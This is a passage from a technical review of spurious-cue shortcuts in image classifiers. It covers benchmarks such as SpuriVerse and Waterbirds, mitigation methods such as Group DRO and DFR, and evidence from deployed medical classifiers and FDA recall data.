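The researchers began with 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing collections of photographs. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, got 11,225 of them wrong. They then used GPT-4o to identify errors that a spurious feature might have caused, which left 1,717. Two people reviewed these and kept 194. A typical case would be a photograph of a person holding an umbrella in bright sunshine, where the model answers that it is raining.

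To check the suspected cause, the researchers used an image generator to make ten pictures of each scene with the cue and ten without it. The correct answer was the same in both sets. They kept a case if

accuracy without the cue − accuracy with the cue ≥ 30 percentage points

for at least one of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max. The final benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 124 cases, each with its original photograph and the ten generated pictures that contain the cue.

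This check is better evidence than an explanation of the original error, but it is lenient. If a model is 70% accurate with or without a cue, chance will produce a gap of three pictures out of ten about 11% of the time. With three models, at least one will show such a gap in up to about 30% of cases, so about 57 of the 194 candidates could have passed by chance. Since 124 passed, most of the effects are probably real, but some may not be.

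Some of the cases also count as "spurious correlations" only in a loose sense. In the largest category, with 37.1% of the cases, the model focused on the most prominent object instead of the one in the question. A model can make this error without having learned a link between two things. Another 33.1% involve objects that often appear together, such as ski poles and skiing, and are closer to the example of the duck on the water.

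The table shows some of the scores from June 2025. The "ordinary questions" are a random sample from the same collections.

| Model | Original photographs | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
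| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The best score on the original photographs, 37.9%, is below chance. SpuriVerse contains only questions that GPT-4o had already got wrong, and models often find the same questions hard, so a model would not necessarily fail on 62.1% of the photographs people give it. The 124 cases, which make up 0.2% of the initial questions, are not an estimate of the failure rate either, because the filters may have discarded real cases and nobody chose the questions to represent ordinary use.

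The original photographs and the ordinary questions differ in difficulty as well as in their cues, so the gap between those columns overstates the effect of the cues. Comparing the generated pictures with and without the cue would be fairer. The researchers used that comparison to select cases, but their main results compare the 15 models on ordinary questions.

The Llama model with 90 billion weights did worse than the one with 11 billion on both sets of misleading pictures, although it did better on ordinary questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reason before answering, had the highest scores on the generated pictures. These results are for models available in mid-2025 and may not hold for later ones.

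### Training on some cues and testing on others

Yang, Lee and colleagues also asked whether a model could learn to resist cues in general. They trained two models on 70% of the SpuriVerse cases, used another 10% to choose the best version, and tested on the remaining 20%, whose cues the models had not seen in this training. They repeated this with five random splits.

| Training data | Llama: unseen cues | Llama: ordinary questions | Qwen: unseen cues | Qwen: ordinary questions |
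|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original photographs | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on the generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on photographs with unseen cues but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models had relied on shortcuts to answer ordinary questions, and that the training taught them to use the whole scene instead.

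Another explanation fits the results equally well. In every misleading training picture, the cue pointed to a wrong answer, so a model could have learned a new shortcut: reject whatever answer the most obvious cue points to. It would then fail whenever an umbrella did mean rain. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by testing the trained models on pictures in which the same cues point to the right answer.

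Warning the models also helped. Instructing GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features and answer without using them raised its accuracy on the original photographs from 16.1% to 41.9%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only about two points.

### Whether written explanations mention the cue

Multimodal models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which might let a user spot a shortcut. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) tested 12 models on Waterbirds and CelebA. They used another model, GPT-4.1, to judge whether each explanation gave the spurious feature as a reason for the answer.

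The table shows some of the results on Waterbirds, with the models as they were in the first half of 2025.

| Model | Accuracy, matching background | Accuracy, mismatched background | Explanations that relied on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 93% | 34% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 96% | 64% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 98% | 75% | 88% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 85% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 90% | 70% |

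Larger models in the same family did much better here, unlike on SpuriVerse. The gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds fell from 59 points to 23 across the three Qwen models, and was 7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So scale can greatly reduce errors from one well-known cue.

The share of explanations that relied on the background ranged from 41% to 94% across the 12 models. On CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair, only 0% or 1% of explanations relied on gender. Yet most models were less accurate on blond men and on women without blond hair than on blond women and on men without blond hair. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models rarely mention gender because, unlike a background, it doesn't seem a reasonable clue to mention.

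The models may be leaving out a reason that affected their answers, but the experiment does not prove it. The accuracy gaps on CelebA were much smaller, mostly between two and ten points, and the groups contained photographs of different people. Blond men's hair may be shorter or darker in the pictures, and so harder to label. To find out whether gender changes the answer, researchers would have to alter the person's apparent gender while keeping the hair the same. Until then, a user should not take an explanation that omits gender as evidence that gender played no part.

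### Correcting a model without retraining it

Recent work tries to remove the effect of a cue from zero-shot classification without changing the pretrained model. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues first measured the distance in CLIP's embedding space between each kind of bird photograph and the description "a photo of a waterbird". On average, photographs of landbirds on water were closer to the description than photographs of waterbirds on land.

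Their correction uses reference images from each group. For a new photograph, it measures how far the image lies from a group's reference images compared with how closely those images lie together. This gives a number D, which is high when the new image does not resemble the group. The corrected score is

corrected score = original score / (D + ε)^λ

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and λ sets the strength of the correction. A landbird on water may match the description of a waterbird on water, but it loses score if it doesn't resemble the reference images of that group.

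With the larger CLIP model, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 31.9% to 83.3% and average accuracy from 83.7% to 89.6%. On chest X-rays for COVID-19, worst-group accuracy rose from 44.8% to 65.2% with a model adapted to medical images. On satellite images it rose only from 18.1% to 27.8%. For one CLIP model on CelebA, worst-group accuracy did not improve.

The method does not retrain the model, but it needs labelled examples. On Waterbirds, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used 56 reference images per group, which is the number of waterbirds on land in the training set. A variant infers the background automatically and reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.8% with the same model, but the user must still supply class labels and a description of each background. Neither version can correct for a cue the user has not thought of.

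## Whether fixes that work on benchmarks work elsewhere

Many mitigation methods require the developer to know the cue in advance. Researchers usually test them on benchmarks such as Waterbirds, where every image has a label for the cue. A developer who finds a shortcut that arose naturally needs to know whether the same methods would remove it.

### Giving rare groups more weight

The simplest method makes rare groups count for more during training. The developer multiplies each image's loss by a weight:

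weight of image i = number of training images / number of images in its group

The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, including 3,498 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on land. Weighting each image by the inverse of its group's share of the set gives all four groups equal total weight, so the background no longer predicts the bird. Each landbird on land gets a weight of about 1.4 and each waterbird on land about 86, so one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land.

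Resampling has the same aim. The developer either draws from every group equally often or discards images until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 photographs, drawing equally would repeat those photographs many times, and discarding would leave only 224 images in total.

Group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize over θ: max over groups g of [ (1/n_g) · Σ over images i in g of loss(f_θ(x_i), y_i) ]

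Here n_g is the number of training images in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group, and the weights add up to 1. At each step it takes an image from some group, multiplies that group's weight by exp(η × loss), and rescales all the weights. It then adjusts the network by an amount proportional to q_g. A group with a high loss therefore gains influence until its loss falls. In simple reweighting, the weights depend only on group sizes.

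Sagawa and colleagues found that with the usual settings, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. The network had fitted almost every training image, so no group had a high loss for the method to reduce. Group DRO helped only when they prevented this by stopping training early or by penalizing large weights much more than usual. With the strong penalty, its worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%, while that of ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

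The table shows their comparison after a search for good settings.

| Training method | Waterbirds: average / worst group | CelebA: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% / 63.7% | 94.9% / 47.8% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 95.1% / 88.0% | 92.9% / 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% / 91.4% | 92.9% / 88.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from balancing the groups, which is much simpler than Group DRO.

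### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes deep feature reweighting (DFR), a method that needs less computation. It relies on the finding that ordinary training usually teaches a network features of both the bird and the background, even when its predictions depend mostly on the background. Changing the last layer's weights on these features may therefore be enough to make the network robust to the spurious correlation.

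The developer trains a network in the ordinary way, without group labels, and discards its last layer. The next step needs a small, separate set of images with equal numbers from every group. The remaining layers turn each of these images into a list of features, and the developer fits a new last layer to the features with logistic regression, a standard method for training linear classifiers.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) report in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* that DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 91.1%. A network trained with Group DRO reached 90.6%, and retraining its last layer with DFR did not improve that figure. Results were similar on their other data sets, and they conclude that Group DRO mainly helps a network weight its features better, not learn better ones.

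DFR cannot use a feature that the network discards before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that this sometimes happens to important attributes. They retrained the classifier on features selected from all the layers and report higher worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### What the developer has to know first

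Reweighting and Group DRO need a group label for every training image. DFR needs labels only for its small balanced set, which *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes as "unaffected by spurious features". Researchers usually also use worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation images to choose settings, such as when to stop training.

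Researchers get this information automatically when they plant the cue themselves. The program that pastes a duck onto a lake can record "water" at the same time, and researchers can produce as many images of ducks on land as they need. If the cue occurs naturally, somebody has to discover it, label it and find enough exceptions.

Labelling images by group takes more work in some datasets than in others. CelebA already has labels for hair colour, and about 6% of its blond people are men, so a developer who needed 100 blond men would have to check about 1,700 blond faces. Labelling chest drains requires someone who can read an X-ray. Izmailov and colleagues had no drain labels for their training X-rays, so they could not use Group DRO or group reweighting on them.

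Even complete group labels may miss some spurious correlations, and *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* reports that the labels in standard benchmarks do. Additional experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that Group DRO can still work when the groups are imperfect, but a developer needs some idea of the spurious cue to define groups at all.

### Methods that guess the groups

Some methods avoid group labels by guessing which images are exceptions. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains an auxiliary network to pick up the shortcut, on the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn than core features. The images that this network gets wrong are then probably exceptions, and they receive more weight in training the main network:

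weight of an image = auxiliary network's loss / (auxiliary network's loss + main network's loss)

If the auxiliary network has learned to identify waterbirds by the water around them, a photo of a duck on land has a high loss and gets a weight near 1, while a photo of a duck on water gets a low weight.

Kuang and colleagues found that using an auxiliary network's loss to weight training images works only when most of the images carry a strong misleading cue. When few do, the auxiliary network has no shortcut on most images, so it learns to recognize the object itself. Its loss on those images falls, and they get low weights. The main network therefore learns little from the images that show the object without a misleading cue, which are the ones it could learn most from.

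Their remedy is to cut the auxiliary network's training images into patches and shuffle them. This destroys shapes but leaves most of the colour and texture, so the network can still learn background colour but has difficulty learning digits. The table shows accuracy on test images whose cue contradicts the class, except in the last row, which covers all test images. The three figures are for ordinary training, LfF, and LfF with shuffling.

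| Cue in the training set | Digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| All ten cues indicate a class, 98% reliable | 48.5% / 65.6% / 66.9% | 29.4% / 35.3% / 37.1% |
| One cue indicates a class, 98% reliable | 85.2% / 58.0% / 90.6% | 55.9% / 47.7% / 54.8% |
| All ten cues indicate a class, 50% reliable | 91.1% / 68.4% / 91.0% | 62.5% / 55.0% / 62.0% |
| No cue indicates a class | 94.1% / 70.2% / 93.2% | 67.9% / 52.0% / 57.3% |

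LfF helped on the usual benchmark design in the top row and did harm everywhere else. Shuffling removed most of that harm, but LfF with shuffling was still slightly worse than ordinary training on photographs with rare or weak cues, and more than ten points worse on photographs without any spurious cue. Using such a method as a precaution is therefore risky when a developer is not sure that a shortcut exists. Shuffling also relies on shape being a feature of the object and not of the cue. A chest drain has a distinctive shape, so shuffling might make it hard for the auxiliary network to detect the drain too.

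The failures with rare cues were all seen in tests where the cues were planted. The only natural image set in Kuang and colleagues' tests was CelebA, where the cue is fairly common. They used it to test a related method, Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a network briefly and then trains a second one with extra weight on the images that the first got wrong. JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 73.1% but lowered average accuracy from 95.8% to 80.5%. With shuffling, worst-group accuracy rose to 81.6% and average accuracy to 86.9%, both still below Group DRO's.

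### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

All these tests measure dependence on a single cue. Li and colleagues used UrbanCars, which has two planted cues, the background and an object beside the car, to test how reducing dependence on one cue affects dependence on the other. They gave each method labels only for the background. The table shows how far accuracy fell below the network's accuracy on images with the cues in the same proportions as in training.

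| Method, with background labels only | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.6 points | 11.3 points | 68.5 points |
| Group DRO | 4.2 points | 26.9 points | 56.5 points |
| DFR | 9.8 points | 13.6 points | 58.9 points |

Group DRO made the network depend less on the background but more on the object. This is probably because balancing the cars across backgrounds makes the background useless as a clue, while the object still matches the car in 95% of images on each background and so becomes the easiest reliable cue left. When the researchers supplied labels for the object instead of the background, the drop in accuracy from a misleading background grew from 15.4 points to 31.4.

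Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on which cue misleads more often in real use. The reported figures imply that the ordinary and Group DRO networks would both score about 75% if all four combinations of matching and misleading cues were equally common. Group DRO would have moved errors between groups without reducing their total number. Given labels for both cues, Group DRO would score about 84%.

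Methods that guess the groups have the same problem, and the result depends on when they guess, because networks trained on UrbanCars learn to use the background before the object. When JTT guessed the groups with a network trained for one pass through the data, it reduced the accuracy lost to a misleading background from 15.3 to 8.1 points but increased the accuracy lost to a misleading object from 11.2 to 13.3. With a network trained for two passes, the background loss rose to 23.3 points and the object loss fell to 5.3.

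The evidence from natural cues is weaker. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network on images with altered backgrounds. The accuracy lost on unfamiliar backgrounds fell from 5.2 to 4.7 points. They also measured dependence on a watermark by how much adding it raised accuracy on cartons, and that gain grew from 30 to 36 points. But ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs of cartons, so six points is three photographs. Several other methods showed increases of the same size, so chance is a less likely explanation, though all were tested on the same 50 photographs.

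Li and colleagues' own method trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, such as a changed background or an added watermark. Another layer estimates which kind of alteration a new image contains and combines their outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, the drop in accuracy when both cues were misleading shrank to 5.9 points. On ImageNet, the watermark's effect on cartons shrank to 10 points, and the drop in accuracy from unfamiliar backgrounds to 3.8. The method doesn't need cue labels on individual images, but developers must still know which kinds of cue to alter. The ImageNet test also favoured the method because its training included watermarks like those in the test.

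### Why benchmarks disagree about the best method

A method that wins on one well-known benchmark can do poorly on another, so a developer who simply looks up the winner may choose badly. Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 methods and found that the best one on Waterbirds, DFR, was the second-worst on NICO++, which varies the context around each object. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly.

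They propose three tests of whether a benchmark is a valid measure of these methods:

- **ERM failure:** ordinary training must do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- **Discriminative power:** the benchmark must give different methods different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark must rank methods much as other benchmarks with a similar problem do.

A version of the nine-class ImageNet photographs from *Noise or Signal* failed all three. After ordinary training, the standard deviation of accuracy across its groups was only 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds, partly because this version has no background labels, so its groups are just the classes.

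To test convergent validity, Bell and colleagues needed a measure of how much a spurious correlation contributes to a benchmark's difficulty. They train one network in the ordinary way and another with group reweighting, then compare how much probability each gives to the correct labels in the worst group:

K = log [ P(correct labels | worst-group images, reweighted network) / P(correct labels | worst-group images, ordinary network) ]

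K is zero if both networks do equally well. It is high if discouraging the shortcut helps the worst group a lot, and negative if reweighting lowers that group's performance. K depends on how easily the network can learn the cue and the class, as well as how often they occur together. When the researchers hid the Waterbirds backgrounds under random noise, K fell, although the labels were as strongly correlated as before.

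| Data set | Cue | K |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | gender | 2.39 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | race and gender | 1.35 |
| Waterbirds | background | 1.32 |
| Colored MNIST | colour | 0.80 |
| NICO++ | context | −0.47 |

The two highest K values are for correlations that nobody planted, so a natural cue can matter as much as the one in Waterbirds. But K does not isolate the effect of the cue, because group reweighting also evens out class sizes. The best method on CheXpert corrects only for class size, so some of CheXpert's high K may come from unequal classes.

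K is negative for NICO++, so something other than the context may make its worst group difficult. If so, DFR's poor rank there shows that it does not help with that other problem, not that it fails to remove a shortcut. The ranking may also be partly noise. NICO++ has 60 classes and six contexts, so its worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy among up to 360. Bell and colleagues' results for it include worst-group accuracies of 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%, which are 1/45 apart. Averages over three training runs would differ by steps of this size if the worst group had only about 15 test photographs.

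### Household photographs from different regions

Bell and colleagues then tried their measure on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. Earlier studies had found that image classifiers do significantly worse on photographs from non-Western regions. The task was to sort the objects into 42 classes, and the possible spurious feature was the region.

K was low, which suggests that a link between region and class is not the main reason for the regional gaps. Objects of the same class may instead look different from region to region. If most of the stoves in the training photographs are white metal boxes, a network may fail to recognize a clay stove even if it ignores the rest of the kitchen. Reweighting the available photographs can't help much if few of them show clay stoves, but adding more photographs of clay stoves might.

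Bell and colleagues suggest finding the benchmark whose K is closest to that of the new data and using the method that did best on it. For Dollar Street, the closest benchmark was NICO++, and its best method reached a worst-group accuracy of 59.25% on Dollar Street. That was 0.6 points higher than the 58.65% reached by Group DRO, the method with the highest average over all the benchmarks.

Across the eight data sets used to test this rule, the chosen method beat Group DRO by about 0.3 points on average. Resampling the groups every time would have done about half a point better than the rule, mainly because the rule led to a poor choice on one data set. Resampling, reweighting and Group DRO were all among the consistently good methods, so a developer with group labels could reasonably start with resampling. Calculating K also requires group labels, so a developer who has not yet identified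 the cue cannot use the rule.

### Better networks and natural cues

The choice of network can matter more than the choice of mitigation method. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on each of a satellite image dataset and a chest X-ray dataset. They then applied DFR to every network and used the resulting worst-group accuracy to measure how well it had learned the core features.

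Networks with higher ordinary accuracy usually had higher worst-group accuracy after DFR. Ordinary accuracy accounted for nearly all of the variation in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, and about 80% of it on the satellite images. The best network, a large pretrained ConvNeXt, reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, well above Group DRO with the usual smaller network. This supports the view that improving a network in general also improves its core features.

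The network may still not use those features without further help. Before DFR, many of the networks on Waterbirds had worst-group accuracies of around 20%, with little relation to their average accuracy. Waterbirds is also a poor test of feature learning for pretrained networks, because a ResNet-50 that had never trained on it reached 88.2% once the researchers fitted a last layer to its features.

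The next table shows how much DFR helped a standard network on each data set. The figures are worst-group accuracies, except for the X-rays. The task there was to detect a collapsed lung, and the figure is the lower of the AUCs for patients with and without a chest drain.

| Data set | Cue | Ordinary training | After DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background (planted) | 69% | 91% |
| CelebA | gender (natural) | 44% | 89% |
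| Satellite images | region of the world (natural) | 31% | 42% |
| Chest X-rays | chest drain (natural) | 0.69 | 0.72 |

DFR worked as well on CelebA's natural correlation as on the planted one, so these methods can work on natural cues too. The improvement on the satellite images was smaller, and part of it may have come from retraining the last layer on more recent images. Those images and the test images both came from later years than the original training images.

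On the X-rays, DFR often made little difference, and ordinary accuracy accounted for only about 20% of the variation in the results after DFR. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the networks may already have been weighting their features correctly. In that case, the networks would do poorly on patients without a drain mainly because those patients' collapses are hard to see, not because the networks rely on the drain. But DFR would also fail if the networks had never learned to recognize a subtle collapse because they could use the drain instead during training. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train a new network only on patients without drains and test whether it detects the collapses that the others miss.

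## What is known about classifiers in use

Researchers built most of the classifiers discussed so far for their own experiments, and nobody relied on the answers. To show that a shortcut caused a deployment failure, a study needs a classifier that people use. It also needs a reliable record of the classifier's errors, made by comparing its answers with a trustworthy outcome such as a biopsy result. And it needs a test that changes only the suspected cue, because errors can rise at a new site for many reasons, as they did in the camera-trap experiments.

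If researchers ran that test on the images a classifier had received in use, they could calculate how much of the trouble came from the cue:

share of errors due to the cue = (errors on the images as received − errors on the same images without the cue) / errors on the images as received

For one commercial classifier, which looks for skin cancer, researchers have published most of the necessary evidence, but in separate studies.

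### Surgical ink on moles

Dermatologists photograph moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with a built-in light. Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it, so photographs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, may show ink more often than photographs of harmless moles do.

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested whether ink markings on the skin affected a convolutional network trained on more than 120,000 images and approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three sets of images of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, one without ink, one with ink and one with the ink cropped out. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

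| Images | Benign moles wrongly flagged | Melanomas caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 17 of 107 (15.9%) | 22 of 23 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 58 of 107 (54.2%) | 23 of 23 | 0.922 |
| Cropped to the mole | 3 of 107 (2.8%) | 23 of 23 | 0.993 |

Sutton (2019), in *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis*, reports that ink raised the average melanoma score of the benign moles from 0.16 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that of the melanomas from 0.94 to 1.00. Because both averages rose, most melanomas still ranked above most moles, and the AUC fell only a little. But clinics use a fixed threshold, and at that threshold false alarms more than tripled.

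This test changes little besides the cue. Two photographs of the same mole can differ slightly in angle or lighting, but that is unlikely to explain 41 extra false alarms, and heatmaps also highlighted the ink. Cropping is a less precise test. The cropped images produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink, perhaps by making the mole larger in the picture.

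Every benign mole in the marked set had ink on it, which would not be true in a clinic. If a share q of a clinic's benign moles had ink and the rates in the table held there, then

false alarm rate ≈ 15.9% + q × 38.3 percentage points

If one benign mole in ten had ink on it, the false-alarm rate would be about 19.7%, and ink would account for about a fifth of the false alarms. The study does not measure how often benign moles have ink on them in practice.

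The study also did not measure harm to patients. Ink often means that a doctor has already decided to remove the mole, so a false alarm at that stage may change nothing. A more serious danger is that a classifier that has learned to associate ink with melanoma will miss melanomas without ink. The classifier in the study detected 22 of the 23 unmarked melanomas, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 79% to 99%.

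### Scale bars

Some imaging systems add a scale bar to the photograph to show the size of the mole. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial classifier, Moleanalyzer-pro, again on 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas (*Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*). They made six copies of every image, each with a different manufacturer's scale bar.

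The researchers added the bars digitally, so the moles were identical in every copy. Without a bar, the classifier correctly cleared 87.9% of the benign moles. Four of the six bars reduced this to between 0% and 43.9%, and with the worst one the classifier flagged all 107 benign moles. Two bars also significantly reduced the AUC, in one case to 0.520, which is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

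Either cue may be a shortcut, but neither study proves that the classifier learned one. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images, which would explain the first result. The scale bars could have a different explanation, since Yang and colleagues' experiments with planted marks showed that a network may react to a conspicuous mark that appeared in none of its training images. Someone with access to the training images could check whether scale bars were more common on melanomas than on benign moles.

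If a clinic's camera printed the most misleading scale bar on every photograph, the classifier would flag them all, and the staff would probably notice within days. They could more easily miss a smaller rise in false alarms caused by ink on a few moles.

### Errors in two Australian clinics

Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested Moleanalyzer-pro on patients. They list the ink study among earlier tests of the same device. At two skin cancer clinics in Queensland, experienced doctors photographed 373 moles and other pigmented spots that they thought might be melanoma, then removed each one and sent it to a laboratory. The researchers recorded the classifier's score only after the consultation, so it could not influence treatment.

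The laboratories found 114 melanomas. The classifier flagged 72 of them (63.2%) and missed 42. It also flagged 120 of the 259 spots that were not melanoma. Its accuracy was 56.6%. Calling every spot harmless would have been 69.4% accurate but would have missed every melanoma. The AUC was 0.615 at one clinic and 0.602 at the other.

These are real errors, checked against a reliable outcome, but the researchers did not alter any cue, and there are plausible explanations that don't involve a shortcut. The doctors had already excluded everything that looked harmless, which left a harder set of cases. Of the 114 melanomas, 85 had not grown beyond the top layer of the skin, and none of the others was deeper than 1 mm. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues suspect that the training images may not suit Australian patients. They note that American and European studies of the device reported that it caught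 82% to 97% of melanomas, but those studies tested different patients.

Ink or scale bars might explain some of the 120 false alarms. To find out, researchers could edit any such marks out of the Australian photographs and run the classifier again. The formula at the start of the section would then give the share of the errors that the marks caused.

### Poor photographs in Thailand

A classifier can fail in use without relying on any misleading cue. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. The problems came mainly from the quality of the photographs and the difficulty of fitting the system into the nurses' work. *From Proof of Concept to Production*, a commentary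 on the study, concludes that the technology was not yet working well in production.

If a photograph is too dark or blurred to show the damage, even a classifier that relies only on real signs of disease will fail, and a photograph may be that poor. Methods for removing shortcuts would not help, but better lighting might. Testing the classifier on a second, clearer photograph of the same eye would show whether image quality caused the failure.

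A separate trial, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients in a national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, measured against a reference standard from retina specialists. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients, some for signs of disease and others because the system could not grade their images. A bad photograph can therefore send a patient to a specialist even when the classifier makes no mistake about disease. The system could still do badly on some group of patients despite its average accuracy, but the trial shows that weak performance in a clinic need not mean that the classifier learned the wrong features.

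### COVID-19 models that never became fit for use

Some classifiers fail before anyone uses them on patients. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the early research on detecting COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. It found that none of the models was of potential clinical use, because of flaws in method, underlying biases or both.

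The review does not attribute every rejection to shortcuts. But DeGrave and colleagues had shown that networks trained on such data could easily learn left–right markers and other signs of an image's source. If a hospital rejects a model for that reason, there are no wrong diagnoses to report, so the shortcut does not appear in a record of accidents.

Rejections like these also make research models a poor guide to how common shortcuts are in products, because reviewers and regulators may have stopped the worst models. The number of entries in an incident collection is also a poor guide, because an entry can concern flaws in research models rather than harm to patients. For example, the AI Incident Database lists the COVID-19 review itself as Incident 535.

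### Recalls of medical devices

Recalls are one of the few public records of what goes wrong with medical products after release. In the United States, a recall means that a company removes or corrects a product that breaks Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. Researchers who recently analysed recalls of devices that use AI did not list spurious cues among the causes.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices cleared by July 2023. Companies had recalled 40 of them a total of 113 times. The paper gives an example of the fault for each recalled device, including a weak battery, a cracked handle, images that appeared flipped, and software that opened another patient's scan. In one case the fault was "low sensitivity", which delayed diagnosis. A shortcut could cause low sensitivity, but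 so could many other faults.

The way companies and regulators classify recalls makes shortcuts hard to find. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) sorted 162 recalls by official root cause in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. "Software design" accounted for 42%, and companies were still investigating another 23%. The full list of causes, which covers all kinds of device, has 42 entries, including storage and packaging but not training data. A company that discovered a shortcut would probably have to call it a software design problem.

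Wrong results are a common reason for recalls of AI-enabled medical devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) counted 182 recall events among 950 devices and attributed 109 of them to diagnostic or measurement errors. That category would include failures caused by shortcuts, faulty sensors and ordinary programming mistakes.

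Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also searched US fault reports and safety notices from 18 European countries, and sorted the problems into 27 broad types. Of the 903 devices, 26 had at least one report of an output problem, meaning that the results were not what users expected. Again, the type of problem does not show why the result was wrong.

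These studies cover many kinds of devices, including scanners and implants, so only some of the recalls concern image classifiers. Because they cover only medicine, they provide no evidence about wildlife monitoring, industrial inspection or driving.

### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

For a shortcut to appear in a public record, somebody has to notice the errors and report them, the manufacturer has to find the cause, and the record has to name it. Suppose that shortcuts have caused 100 serious failures. Suppose also that users notice 30% of them and report 30% of those, that manufacturers trace the cause in 20% of the reported cases, and that the record names it in 20% of the traced ones. The expected number of traceable entries is

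100 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36

These rates are invented, but they illustrate how easily failures could go unnoticed. If the failures were independent, the chance of finding no entry would be about 70%. Someone who had thought 100 failures and no failures equally likely should still give the 100 failures a probability of about 41% after finding no entry.

Even noticing an error can be hard. When a classifier labels a mole harmless, the doctor may leave it in place, and then no laboratory test reveals the mistake. The Australian researchers could count 42 missed melanomas only because the doctors had removed every suspicious mole, regardless of its score.

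Users are also unlikely to notice that errors cluster in one group unless someone keeps separate figures for each group. Lin and colleagues found that only 60 of the 691 devices (8.7%) came with results for separate groups of patients. Of these, 49 had results by sex, 37 by age, 17 by race or ethnicity and one by skin tone. The share rose from 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% of those cleared later. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that fewer than a third of clinical studies of such devices included data by sex, and only a quarter addressed age groups. But even complete figures by age and sex would not reveal an error that occurs mainly on moles with ink or X-rays without a chest drain.

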